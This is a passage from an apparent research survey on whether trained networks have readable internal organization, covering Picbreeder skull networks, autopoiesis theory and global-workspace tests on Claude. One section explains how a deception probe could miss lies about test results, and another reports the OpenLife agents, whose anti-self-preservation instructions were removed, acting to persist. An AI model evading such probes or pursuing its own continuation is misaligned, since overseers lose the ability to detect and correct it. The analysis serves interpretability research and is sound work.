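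The two skull networks also have different histories. In the Picbreeder lineage, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, then something like a face, and only later a skull. That network began small and grew, and Picbreeder's users weren't aiming for a skull. The other network had a fixed size and was trained by gradient descent directly to produce the skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the evolutionary algorithm. As evidence, they cite a 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley in which the same kind of algorithm, given Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, produced networks more bloated than the originals.

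This history also means that the sweeps somewhat favor Picbreeder's network. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures made by randomly changing weights, so a network was more likely to have descendants if those changes produced sensible pictures. A sweep changes the finished network's weights in much the same way. Nothing in the other network's training rewarded it for still producing sensible pictures when its weights changed. The interiors do differ, but some of the difference may come from what each process selected for, which would make it weaker evidence against gradient descent.

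Gradient descent can produce better organization than it did on the skull. When Do and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomized the remaining weights and retrained it, they got partly organized neurons, many of them symmetric. They also repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer features. They scored each network by the share of weights they could change slightly without stopping a vision-language model from recognizing the object. Networks reduced to the same final size by three standard methods of removing weights scored zero. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped quickly with more or fewer.

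In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including two of the hypothesis's original proposers, reproduced the butterfly contrast. They then obtained more regular neurons by adding a penalty to ordinary gradient descent, though not from every random starting point. The hypothesis therefore makes most sense as a claim about conventional training with a single fixed objective, which is how Kumar and colleagues state it.

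### Replacing the people

Human taste might have been essential to Picbreeder. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which vision-language models selected the pictures. In each session, a model looked at a sample of published pictures and either chose one to build on or started from scratch. It then picked parents from 15 pictures at a time and published a result after 20 generations. The models' collections were less varied than the human one and often contained dozens of near-copies of the same picture.

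One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, bred an image resembling a skull. The researchers varied every weight in the network that generated the image and examined the weights that changed it most. The changes were fairly smooth and mostly left a recognizable skull, unlike those in the network trained by gradient descent. But changing a single weight never neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network's internal organization was somewhere between those of the two networks that Kumar and colleagues had compared.

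This is some evidence that a person needn't do the choosing. It doesn't settle what matters instead because, as Earle and colleagues acknowledge, the new network also came from evolution rather than gradient descent, and its skull is different and cruder. The evidence also comes from a single network, and the search was not entirely free of objectives, since the models were instructed to aim for pictures of familiar objects. Training a network by gradient descent to draw the new skull would at least allow a comparison between networks that produce the same picture.

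### Whether language models are like this

Kumar and colleagues use a picture as an analogy for everything a language model does, with each pixel standing for one input. Most of their evidence for the analogy comes from odd failures. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one. Both cases suggest that the skill is tied to the context in which the model learned it, although GPT-4o could also have failed because its training data lacked pictures of apes' hands.

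GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence against their hypothesis, because the trained skull network produces every pixel correctly and is still disordered inside. That is a fair point, but it means that a model's failures count for the hypothesis while its successes don't count against it. Evidence from inside the models is more useful, but it is mixed.

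One of their better examples is a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board encoded in its activations, which looked like a proper model of the game. Later work found that the network updates this board using many local rules, such as one that applies only after a move on a particular square when two particular neighbors are occupied. Other researchers have found similar collections of rules behind arithmetic in language models. Kumar and colleagues also thought polysemantic neurons probably resulted from fracture and entanglement. That argument looks weaker now that Cammarata and others at Goodfire report far fewer such neurons, and Sheppard and colleagues decline to assume a link. Clean neurons don't rule out fracture, since a network could have one clear neuron for adding pencils and another for adding chickens.

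Against this, Sheppard and colleagues point to studies that found simple, regular shapes in language models' activations for counting, days of the week and colors. The J-space also looks like evidence of sharing, since the same few vectors serve several kinds of question. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers a reason to expect at least the factored half of the ideal. Suppose a model has to keep track of three independent things, each of which can be in one of four states. It could represent its expectations about every combination or about each thing separately:

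every combination: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 dimensions

each thing separately: (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 9 dimensions

Each variable needs only three of its four probabilities, because the four add up to one. While the variables remain independent, representing them separately takes less room and loses no information, so it suits a model with limited room. But the representation may still not be unified, because a model could keep color and number apart and still compute number in two places.

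Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the evidence conflicts because some topics are represented in a more fractured way than others. When a topic has plenty of training data, a general solution may be the only one that fits all of it. Many different solutions fit a handful of examples, and most of them are probably fractured. That would explain why counting improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It would also mean that we can infer little from a model's tidy representation of the days of the week about how it represents something rare. As a sign that newer models still have the problem, they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't alter its meaning, though that drop could have other causes.

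### What this means for a reader

Fracture has little to do with whether organization lasts. Once the weights are frozen, the trained skull network keeps its organization just as the Picbreeder network does, and it draws the same skull every time. Fracture does make the network harder to read, because interpreting one part explains little of the rest.

Suppose a safety team fits a probe for deception using examples about money, but the model handles deception about test results through a separate mechanism. The probe could work perfectly on money and detect nothing when the model lies about a test. The team would need a separate probe for each context, without knowing how many contexts there are. Ablating one mechanism would likewise leave its duplicates in place. Steering could be worse, because in an entangled network, steering along the chosen direction may also change something unrelated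 that nobody is checking.

How much of this happens depends on where the separate rules combine. The two halves of the fractured rule for drawing eyes share nothing until the picture appears, so a reader would have to find both. In the Othello network, the local rules all update the same encoding of the board, so a reader can read that encoding without knowing the rules. If language models are mostly like the Othello network, reading one encoding could show what a model has inferred in many contexts, but not how it did so.

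Sheppard and colleagues caution that a network nobody can read might be disordered, or might be well organized in a way researchers can't yet describe. No one has a reliable test to tell these apart. For small image networks, researchers can at least look at every neuron and judge by eye.

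## The view that only self-producing systems have organization of their own

One tradition in theoretical biology holds that a system has organization of its own only if its own activity produces and maintains that organization. A living cell meets this standard, but a trained network doesn't, however orderly its neurons are. This view conflicts with an assumption common even among researchers who disagree about how orderly trained networks are, which is that whatever order there is belongs to the network.

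If that is right, the organization someone finds in a network may exist mainly for the person looking, like faces in clouds. Most of the argument's premises about networks are true, but they imply less about interpretability than they seem to.

### Three definitions and one cell

The standard example is again the living cell, whose enzymes and membrane depend on each other. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and one enzyme helps make the membrane's fatty molecules. Both this enzyme and the membrane wear out, so the cell has to keep renewing them.

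The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, in 1972. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) quotes their definition, which describes a network of processes that produce components. These components must continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. In a cell, enzymes and membrane molecules are components, the reactions are the processes, and the membrane marks where the cell ends. A car factory, by contrast, is allopoietic because it produces cars rather than more factories.

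The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen put the idea in terms of causes. An efficient cause, in Aristotle's vocabulary, is whatever brings a change about, as opposed to the material that changes. When a cell makes a membrane molecule, the ingredients are the material and the enzyme is the efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces every efficient cause it needs. The cell meets this definition because its ribosomes, which build proteins, make the enzyme, and other enzymes and ribosomes make those ribosomes. A system that is closed in this sense can still take in food and energy, as the cell does.

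Sarti and Citti (2026), in *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, point out that closure of this kind is a fixed point, something that an operation returns unchanged:

production(enzymes, membrane, …) = (enzymes, membrane, …)

The individual molecules change, but new ones fill the same roles.

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio's version, closure of constraints, distinguishes the time over which a constraint acts from the longer time over which it has to be renewed. A constraint channels a process while staying more or less unchanged itself. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction in a fraction of a second and comes out intact, but it eventually decays and the cell has to replace it. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for this renewal.

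This version is the easiest to apply to a neural network. Weights are constraints on the timescale of a forward pass because they channel the computation without being changed by it. But no forward pass renews them, so they meet only one of the two conditions that the enzyme meets.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats all three definitions as converging on one property, but doesn't treat the underlying models as equivalent. Many systems that look stable lack this property. For example, a flame persists and a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, but neither makes or repairs the constraints it depends on.

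### The argument against trained networks

Applied to AI, the definitions give an argument with four premises:

1. A system has organization of its own only if its own processes produce and maintain that organization.
2. An outside optimizer makes a trained network's weights.
3. Outside hardware preserves them.
4. Nothing the network does keeps it in existence.

It follows that a trained network has no organization of its own.

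The premise about the optimizer is true, and Connor and Defant class neural networks as allopoietic largely because an external objective shapes them. But a system's origin can't determine whether it is self-producing, because a new cell also comes from outside processes. It gets its first enzymes and membrane from a parent cell and its genes from a long history of natural selection. The cell counts as self-producing because it then takes over its own upkeep. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a synthetic, nonliving system could qualify in the same way. A network produced by ordinary training could too, if it later maintained itself.

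One could also draw the boundary around the whole training run. The run forms a loop, because the weights determine the outputs, the outputs determine the error, and the error determines the next weights. However, the loop doesn't produce the objective, the training data, the optimizer's code or the chips. A larger system that included the developer, its power supply and the chip factories might come closer to closure, but the organization would then belong to something like an industry, with the network as one of its parts.

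The hardware premise is also true. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a language model on its own doesn't build or maintain its hardware or energy supply. Server memory can correct bits that flip by accident, which is a little like repair, but engineers built that in, and it would preserve a file of random numbers just as well.

The last premise matters most. Heylighen (2026) notes in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* that an organism must obtain energy and nutrients, produce the molecules of its metabolism, repair damage and counter threats to continue existing. It dies if these activities stop, so some states are good for it and others are bad. By contrast, a language model can answer a thousand questions wrongly without any change to its weights.

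Answering well doesn't maintain a model, even if it leads a company to keep the model rather than retire it. People also keep useful hammers, but hammering nails doesn't repair a hammer. It also wouldn't be enough for a model to write the training code for its successor. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish the capacity to produce things, which a robot factory has, from reproduction that passes on the means of self-maintenance, and a model that lacks those means can't reproduce in the second sense.

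The three premises about networks therefore hold for an ordinary deployed model. The dispute is over the first premise and whether a reader needs a network's organization to be "its own" in this sense.

### Meaning for whom

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard offers a reason to care about the first premise. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for someone who knows both the dots and the letter. Bickhard calls a stand-in of this kind an encoding. An encoding has meaning only through someone who already understands what it stands for, so a mind can't consist of encodings alone, because nobody inside it would have that understanding. On this view, when a researcher applies the Jacobian lens to one of Claude's activations and gets "spider", the researcher supplies the meaning, and the activation may mean nothing to the model even if it correlates very reliably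 with spiders.

Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, starts from self-maintenance, and López-Díaz and Gershenson adopt much of it. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it can't do anything different when the wax runs low. A bacterium can change its behavior, swimming straight while the sugar around it increases and tumbling into a new direction when the sugar decreases. Swimming straight presupposes that there is food ahead. If the water contains saccharin instead of sugar, that presupposition is false and the bacterium goes hungry. The bacterium can therefore be wrong, and the error harms it whether or not anyone is watching.

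A network's errors seem different. After researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered that the number of legs was 6, which was wrong for the question. People can explain why the answer was wrong, but the error left the model no worse off.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, make a related objection to computational descriptions in general. To say that a physical system computes something, an observer must decide which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends, and what the states stand for. The physics alone doesn't determine these choices. The main reply comes from mechanistic computationalism, which treats computation as a property of organized physical mechanisms and requires the parts of a description to correspond to parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto consider this an important advance but argue that it only constrains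 the observer's choices and still requires an observer.

For someone building a reading tool, constraint may be enough. Even if every label needs an observer, some labels predict the results of interventions much better than others. The label on the "spider" direction gives a reason to expect 8 legs before the swap and 6 after it. A researcher could relabel the direction "teapot" without violating any law of physics, but the new label would give no reason to expect those results.

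### Measuring closure

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a way to put a number on part of this, the Semantic Closure Index. It concerns a system's interpreters, which are constraints that connect signals or symbols to what the system does. The ribosome is a good example. It reads a genetic message and builds the matching protein, and the cell's genes in turn contain the instructions for building ribosomes. The genes therefore help make the machinery that reads them, which is what "semantic closure" refers to. The index is the weighted share of interpreters that the system makes or maintains for itself:

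SCI = Σ W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i) / Σ W(i)

Here W(i) is how much interpreter *i* matters to the system's continued viability. The term internal(i) is 1 if processes inside the system produce or maintain the interpreter, and functional(i) is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise each is 0.

The table shows this worked out for the cell and a deployed language model. The weights are invented, and the lists are much too short to be realistic.

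| System | Interpreter | W | Internal | Functional | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Ribosomes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cell | Enzymes that match amino acids to the genetic code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cell | Sugar receptor in the membrane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model | Token lookup table | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model | Attention and neurons | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model | Unembedding | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

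cell: (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1

model: (0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0

The membrane-building enzyme isn't in the table because it doesn't handle signals, though the receptor sits in the membrane the enzyme helps build. All the model's interpreters are functional, since removing any of them would ruin its output. The model scores zero only because outside processes made its interpreters and preserve them.

The weights should reflect viability, but a deployed model has no real viability. Strictly, then, all its weights are zero and the index is 0/0, which the definition rules out. To give a score, the table has to base the weights on something like importance for accurate output, which is a standard that people chose. A supporter of the theory would probably say this is why the model has no organization of its own.

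The score also depends on the boundary. A virus relies on a host cell's ribosomes to read its genes, so it scores about 0 alone, while virus and host together score about 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore insist on naming the boundary first. They also prefer a profile to a single number, with each constraint given a value between 0 and 1. That value reflects the evidence that the constraint matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nobody outside keeps supplying it. The most direct test is to interrupt a constraint and see whether the system's own processes restore or replace it. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these measures as a first step, and none has been properly validated.

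### Attempts to build it

The theory doesn't limit self-production to carbon-based systems, and people have been trying to build self-producing systems in computers for half a century. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simulation of a very simple cell. Particles move around a grid. When two substrate particles meet near a catalyst, they turn into a link. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst can't. Links decay at random, which opens gaps in the ring. The catalyst keeps producing new links inside, and one of them can drift into a gap and close it.

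The ring is a boundary that the system makes and repairs, and the repair depends on the ring, which keeps the catalyst and the spare links together. The ring and catalyst closely resemble the cell's membrane and enzyme. The main difference is that nothing in the simulation makes the catalyst, which never wears out, so the system isn't closed to efficient causation. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the simulation in 1997, they also found that the repair depended on a rule missing from the original description, which stops spare links near the ring from bonding to each other too soon.

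A skeptic could add that the decay is itself programmed. Real membranes fall apart on their own, whereas a simulated link would last as long as the computer if programmers hadn't written a rule to remove it. Bishop and Nasuto quote John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, however, hold that life is inherently computational, according to Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. If they are right, self-production in software might be real self-production.

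Connor and Defant offer a more abstract candidate, Minary, which they argue is the first provable model of an autopoietic building block for computation. It consists of several evaluators, called perspectives, each with a fixed competency between 0 and 1 on each of several topics. At every step, the system picks some topics at random and gives each a random signal. A perspective's response to a topic is the signal minus the perspective's competency on that topic, plus a running adjustment. Each perspective then moves its adjustment slightly toward the gap between the group's average response and its own.

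With one topic, two perspectives with competencies of 0.8 and 0.4, and adjustments that start at zero, two different signals give:

signal 0.9: responses 0.1 and 0.5, average 0.3, gaps +0.2 and −0.2

signal 0.5: responses −0.3 and 0.1, average −0.1, gaps +0.2 and −0.2

The gaps are the same because every perspective receives the same signal, which cancels when the system subtracts a response from the average. What the system learns therefore depends on the competencies, not on the size of the signals. In this example the adjustments settle at +0.1 and −0.1, and they drift back if changed. Connor and Defant prove more generally that the adjustments converge to a single stable distribution.

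Minary's achievement is real, but it looks more like self-restoration than self-production. The designer supplies its competencies and its update rule, and Minary never makes or renews either. Minary also shows that a closed loop needn't contain anything useful to a reader. Someone who inspected its settled adjustments would learn how the designer had set the competencies, but nothing about the signals it had received.

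In the most ambitious recent attempt, *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, and the run was still going when they reported on it. Each agent combines a language model that remembers nothing between sessions with other processes that handle memory, perception and evaluation. Every call uses part of a monthly budget, and an agent that exhausts it counts as dead. The agents have no assigned task, but the researchers removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, so the wish to persist didn't arise entirely unprompted.

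Each agent writes files about how to act and who it is, and the system feeds these back to the model whenever the agent wakes. The agent thus helps produce the conditions for its own next state. At first, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a message to "the next self who wakes up". The group later earned its first outside income.

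Of these systems, OpenLife comes closest to Heylighen's condition that an organism must act to go on existing. It falls far short of closure to efficient causation, because the agents don't change the weights of the models they run on, and people created their accounts, repaired their failures and made changes the agents asked for. The agents die under a budget rule that the researchers could waive. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life. The part that the agents do produce is ordinary text. After ten weeks, sami's memory was a graph of 2,690 connected items, many of them short statements that anyone could read without a probe.

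Chemistry may be a more promising route. López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce in the laboratory and whose parts really break down. But they expect the bubbles to score low on the index, because nothing in them builds an interpreter.

### From "not self-producing" to "nothing worth reading"

Even if no trained network has organization of its own in the biologists' sense, a network could still contain something to read, just as a printed page can be read although it doesn't maintain itself.

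A record doesn't need an author to be readable. A defender might answer that a page is readable because its author meant something, whereas nobody wrote "spider" into Claude's activations. But climate scientists can date a volcanic eruption from a layer of ash in an ice core, even though nobody wrote the layer and the ice doesn't rebuild itself. They can do this because eruptions reliably leave ash and the cold has preserved it. Activations can carry information in much the same way, and unlike the ash, they also affect what the system does next.

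Neither of the two skull networks does anything to produce or preserve its own weights, so both would score zero on the index. Self-production therefore can't explain why the one from Picbreeder is far easier to read.

Full self-production might even make a system harder to read. The open-ended systems at the far end of López-Díaz and Gershenson's scheme can change what they sense, which variables matter to them and how they interpret signals. After such a change, what a probe was fitted to detect might no longer exist. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former interpretability researcher, argues that AI can never be conscious because it is software that people can copy, reset and repeat endlessly, while an organism changes irreversibly. Interpretability depends on these same properties of software. The spider experiment works because researchers can run the same model on the same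 prompt twice and change one thing, which biologists can't do with a cell because they can't return it to an earlier state.

The argument does affect whose meaning a tool reads. If Bickhard is right, a reading of "spider" describes what an activation means to people, given how the model behaves, and not what it means to the model. That could matter a great deal for other questions, including whether AI can be conscious. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) identifies autopoiesis as the property Seth relies on, and notes that an argument of this kind works only if ordinary AI lacks the property and consciousness requires it.

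Applied to interpretability, the argument needs a different second step, that readable structure requires autopoiesis. Seth's case about consciousness doesn't establish this. Neither does *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), whose conclusion is about subjective experience. Tononi's integrated information theory ties experience to physical causal structure rather than to life. In *Unconscious by default*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) disputes part of their argument and thinks AI systems can and should be studied in psychological and computational terms. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether a given mental function requires biological detail. Experiments on the J-space already suggest that readable structure doesn't require it.

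### What a defender can still say

The best reply accepts all this about spiders but denies that it holds for intentions. Safety teams mostly want to know whether a model intends to deceive someone. A page with the words "I will steal the car" printed on it doesn't intend to steal anything. If nothing can go well or badly for a network, a probe for deceptive intent may detect only a pattern that resembles the writing of people who had such intentions. Calling that pattern an intention would then be a mistake, and perhaps a serious one if it led a team to expect the model to pursue a goal steadily when it was only reproducing patterns from its training text.

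This is a fair warning about labels, but it doesn't make the reading useless. Someone who reads a thermostat's setting learns when the heater will come on, though the setting means nothing to the thermostat. If a pattern reliably comes before a cover-up, and removing it prevents the cover-up, a safety team has good reason to watch for it, whatever they call it. They would need to test how far the pattern predicts behavior in new situations, because they couldn't assume it works like a human intention.

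A defender of this view can also appeal to durability. If an enzyme stops making membrane, the cell fails and makes no more of that enzyme. A direction in a network doesn't depend on its own function in this way. During training, the optimizer serves as a substitute, because a change that ruins a useful direction increases the error and later steps tend to reverse it. But this protects only the directions that the training data happen to use. When a developer fine-tunes the model on narrower data, a direction that once represented "deception" could shift or come to serve another function, and the network's continued existence doesn't depend on keeping it.

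That objection is about how long readings last, which can be tested. Meeting it requires much less than autopoiesis. A network that restored its representations after a disturbance would be enough, even if people still made its chips, paid for its electricity and chose its training data.

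## The view that internal states must be sustained by ongoing activity

A weaker requirement than self-production is that a system's own activity sustain its states. Someone who keeps a phone number in mind by repeating it meets this requirement, and loses the number when they stop. Writing the number down doesn't meet it, because the paper preserves the number without any activity.

Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, distinguish two kinds of self-organization. In operational self-organization, a finished network settles into stable states as it runs. In adaptive self-organization, the network also builds and rebuilds itself. The sustained-activity view requires only the first, so it doesn't matter who made the weights. A standard transformer still seems to fall short, because activations pass through its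 layers once and the software then discards most of them.

### Settling after a push

The simplest system that holds its own state in place is a single number *x* and a rule for updating it:

new *x* = 0.5*x* + 1

If *x* is 2, the rule returns 2, so 2 is a fixed point. If someone pushes *x* to 6, the next values are 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Every step halves the distance to 2, so a push of any size fades away:

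new *x* − 2 = 0.5(*x* − 2)

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that nearby states converge on. The simplest kind is a fixed point, a single state that stays the same over time. Another is a limit cycle, in which the system repeats the same series of states.

This stability has a cost. Wherever *x* starts, it ends at 2, so someone who finds it there learns nothing about what happened earlier. A system that is to remember something needs at least two attractors, as in this rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

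new *x* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

from 0.4: 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, … toward 0

from 0.6: 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, … toward 1

The rule turns a small difference around 0.5 into a yes or a no, and then holds that answer against small pushes.

### Ignition

The global neuronal workspace theory holds that many specialized processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call this entry ignition. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, activity suddenly amplifies itself and becomes sustained across much of the brain. A picture too faint to notice causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies out. A picture at the threshold of awareness can cause either response on different trials.

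The evidence from people is mixed. Scientific American's *What Does It 'Feel' Like to Be a Chatbot?* describes a public event in 2023 that set workspace theory against its main rival, integrated information theory, in an "adversarial collaboration" between supporters of the two. The Cogitate Consortium published the full results in *Nature* in 2025, and they challenged both theories. Workspace theory had predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain. The researchers didn't find that either, although activity there lasted about as long as the picture. Ignition is therefore a useful comparison for AI systems, but not a settled standard.

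### What Claude has and lacks

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare global workspace theory with Claude's J-space. They see many parallels, including the J-space's limited capacity and its role in deliberate reasoning but not in routine skills.

There is also evidence of broadcasting. Attention in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads, and some specialize in copying J-space content from one position to another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that when researchers planted a concept in Claude's activations and asked about it, Claude reported the concept 54% of the time. This fell to 9% after the researchers ablated the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that did the most copying. Ablating the same number of random heads did not impair its reports.

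Dehaene and Naccache found two main things missing. The first draft of Anthropic's paper hadn't shown ignition, and Claude has almost no activity that sustains itself without input. To test for ignition, they proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. Images at the threshold should produce two clusters of responses, and holding two things in mind at once should cause interference.

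Anthropic's later analyses partly address this. In the experiment that blended the vectors for two countries, the most ambiguous blends produced early-layer activations about halfway between the two. By the middle of the network, the J-space component was usually close to one country or the other, while the rest of the activation was often still in between.

This looks like the rule with two attractors, but it differs from the proposed test in two ways. Both countries were present in the blend, so the experiment shows how Claude settles which concept to represent, and is weaker evidence about whether it represents a faint one at all. The two clusters also came from different sentences, whereas a brain can end up in either state when shown the same picture on different trials. A transformer given the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding errors.

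Outside support is also partial. *Verbalizable Representations* cites earlier work by Janiak and colleagues that found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda reports replicating the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He isn't convinced by all the finer claims about the J-space's structure, which include those about ignition.

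Claude showed less interference than people do on this test. It copied out a sentence while thinking about two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token. If one topic was present, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control without competition. When Claude had to think about citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2, the two overlapped only 9% of the time, against 29% in the control. The answer to the calculation appeared somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the calculation to do. Calculation seems to compete for space in a way that merely holding a concept in mind doesn't.

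Another proposal from Dehaene and Naccache comes closer to testing whether Claude sustains anything. Animals can learn without conscious access that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but they seem to need access when a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested an equivalent in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with unrelated words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that ablating the J-space makes Claude worse at this when the gap is long but not when the words are adjacent. This links the J-space to bridging a gap, but it doesn't show that anything kept "violin" active in the meantime, since Claude could have used attention to look back at the word when needed.

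### Layers and tokens as loops

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the lack of loops may matter less than it appears to, partly because successive layers can act like steps in time. A loop that runs three times computes *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))), and so do three layers that each compute *f*. *Verbalizable Representations* goes further, arguing that a layered network can do anything a loop can for up to as many steps as it has layers, and can do more because its layers needn't be identical. It uses this to answer recurrent processing theory, which holds that a single sweep through the brain's visual areas is always unconscious. The paper suggests that the number of successive steps may be what matters, rather than the feedback.

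This is convincing for the amplifying part of ignition, since a stack of layers that each applied the rule with two attractors would separate 0.4 from 0.6 just as well as a loop would. It is less convincing for the sustaining part, because the process stops at the last layer. Even before that, a vector in the residual stream lasts by default because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, so a concept that no layer changes stays there, like the phone number on paper.

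Their other reason is that each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. This loop can run for as long as the model keeps writing, but it carries little information at each step. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at a single position contains thousands of numbers.

Attention carries more information from one token to the next than the written text does, but only toward later layers. At each position, a layer can use what the layers before it computed at earlier positions. If the model reaches a conclusion at layer 80, layer 81 can use it at the next token, but layer 40 can't unless the model writes the conclusion down. A person can think about something silently for minutes, whereas a standard transformer runs out of layers and has to write something. The model's output does feed back into it as input, but much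 of what this loop carries is visible in the text.

The contents of the J-space persist from token to token. When Claude reads a list of animals followed by colors, the animal words stay in the J-space until the colors begin, then disappear within a few words. But the model doesn't have to keep anything active, because attention can look up earlier positions whenever they are useful. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that a model's workspace may therefore change more abruptly than a human one.

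### Whether a recomputed state is the same state

A model can rebuild a deleted key-value cache from the text, and a probe would then give the same reading as before the deletion. On the sustained-activity view, the recomputed activations are still a new state that matches the old one, just as someone who forgets a phone number and reads it off the paper again hasn't kept it in mind.

An intervention can reveal this difference. Suppose a researcher changes "Spain" to "France" in the activations at one position and lets the model continue. The cache now contains keys and values computed from the changed activations, and the model can use them when processing later tokens. If the software discards the cache and recomputes it from the text, the change is lost, except for its effect on what the model has already written. Recomputing the cache makes no difference to someone monitoring an unaltered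 model.

Brains may also rely on storage more than the view assumes. *Verbalizable Representations* mentions an account of working memory in which temporary changes in the connections between neurons can hold an item while the neurons are quiet, and a cue later reactivates it. If this account is right, even a human thought can last a few seconds without continuous activity.

In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with. They aren't yet convinced that these form a unified stream, in which earlier contents help determine what enters next, and they note that nobody has explained how a concept gets into the J-space. If the representations don't form a stream, a safety team that treats ten readings from one conversation as a single train of thought could be inventing the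 connections between them.

### Loops in the hardware

Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced, look for feedback in the physical machine. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) that the theory identifies an experience with the structure of a system's cause-effect power, which is its capacity to affect itself and be affected by itself.

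To measure a system's integrated information, written φ, researchers treat the system as a set of on-off units and list the probability of every next state given every current one. They then look for the way of cutting the system into parts that makes the least difference to how the system determines its own states. The size of that difference is φ.

If two units, A and B, copy each other at every step, cutting either connection changes what happens. But if B copies A and A receives nothing from B, cutting only the connections from B to A changes nothing, so φ (integrated information) is zero. A purely feedforward network always has such a cut, because no connections run from later layers to earlier ones. Its φ is therefore zero, even though, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, a feedforward design can implement any input-output function.

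Feedback is necessary but not sufficient for a high φ. Marshall and colleagues describe a system of four units and a model of an ordinary computer, with 117 units, that simulates it. The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step but goes through the same sequence of states. The four units form one integrated whole. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero and breaks up into 24 small pieces, even though its registers, which store the simulated state, are part of a loop that repeatedly updates them. When the computer simulated a different system, its own causal structure stayed much the same. Tononi and Christof Koch had reached a similar conclusion about simulated brains in *Consciousness* (2014).

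*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes loops in an algorithm from loops in the physical causal structure that runs it. On IIT's account, adding loops to a language model's algorithm, no matter how many, would gain nothing as long as the model ran on conventional chips. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which copy some of the brain's physical organization, would do better.

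IIT's own example shows that someone can read a system's state without the system being integrated, whether or not the theory is right about consciousness. Four of the computer's registers contain the state of the simulated system, so anyone who reads them knows exactly what that system is doing, even though the computer as a whole scores zero for integration. IIT also predicts that silent neurons contribute to an experience as long as they could have fired, so it isn't strictly a theory about activity.

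### Language models with loops

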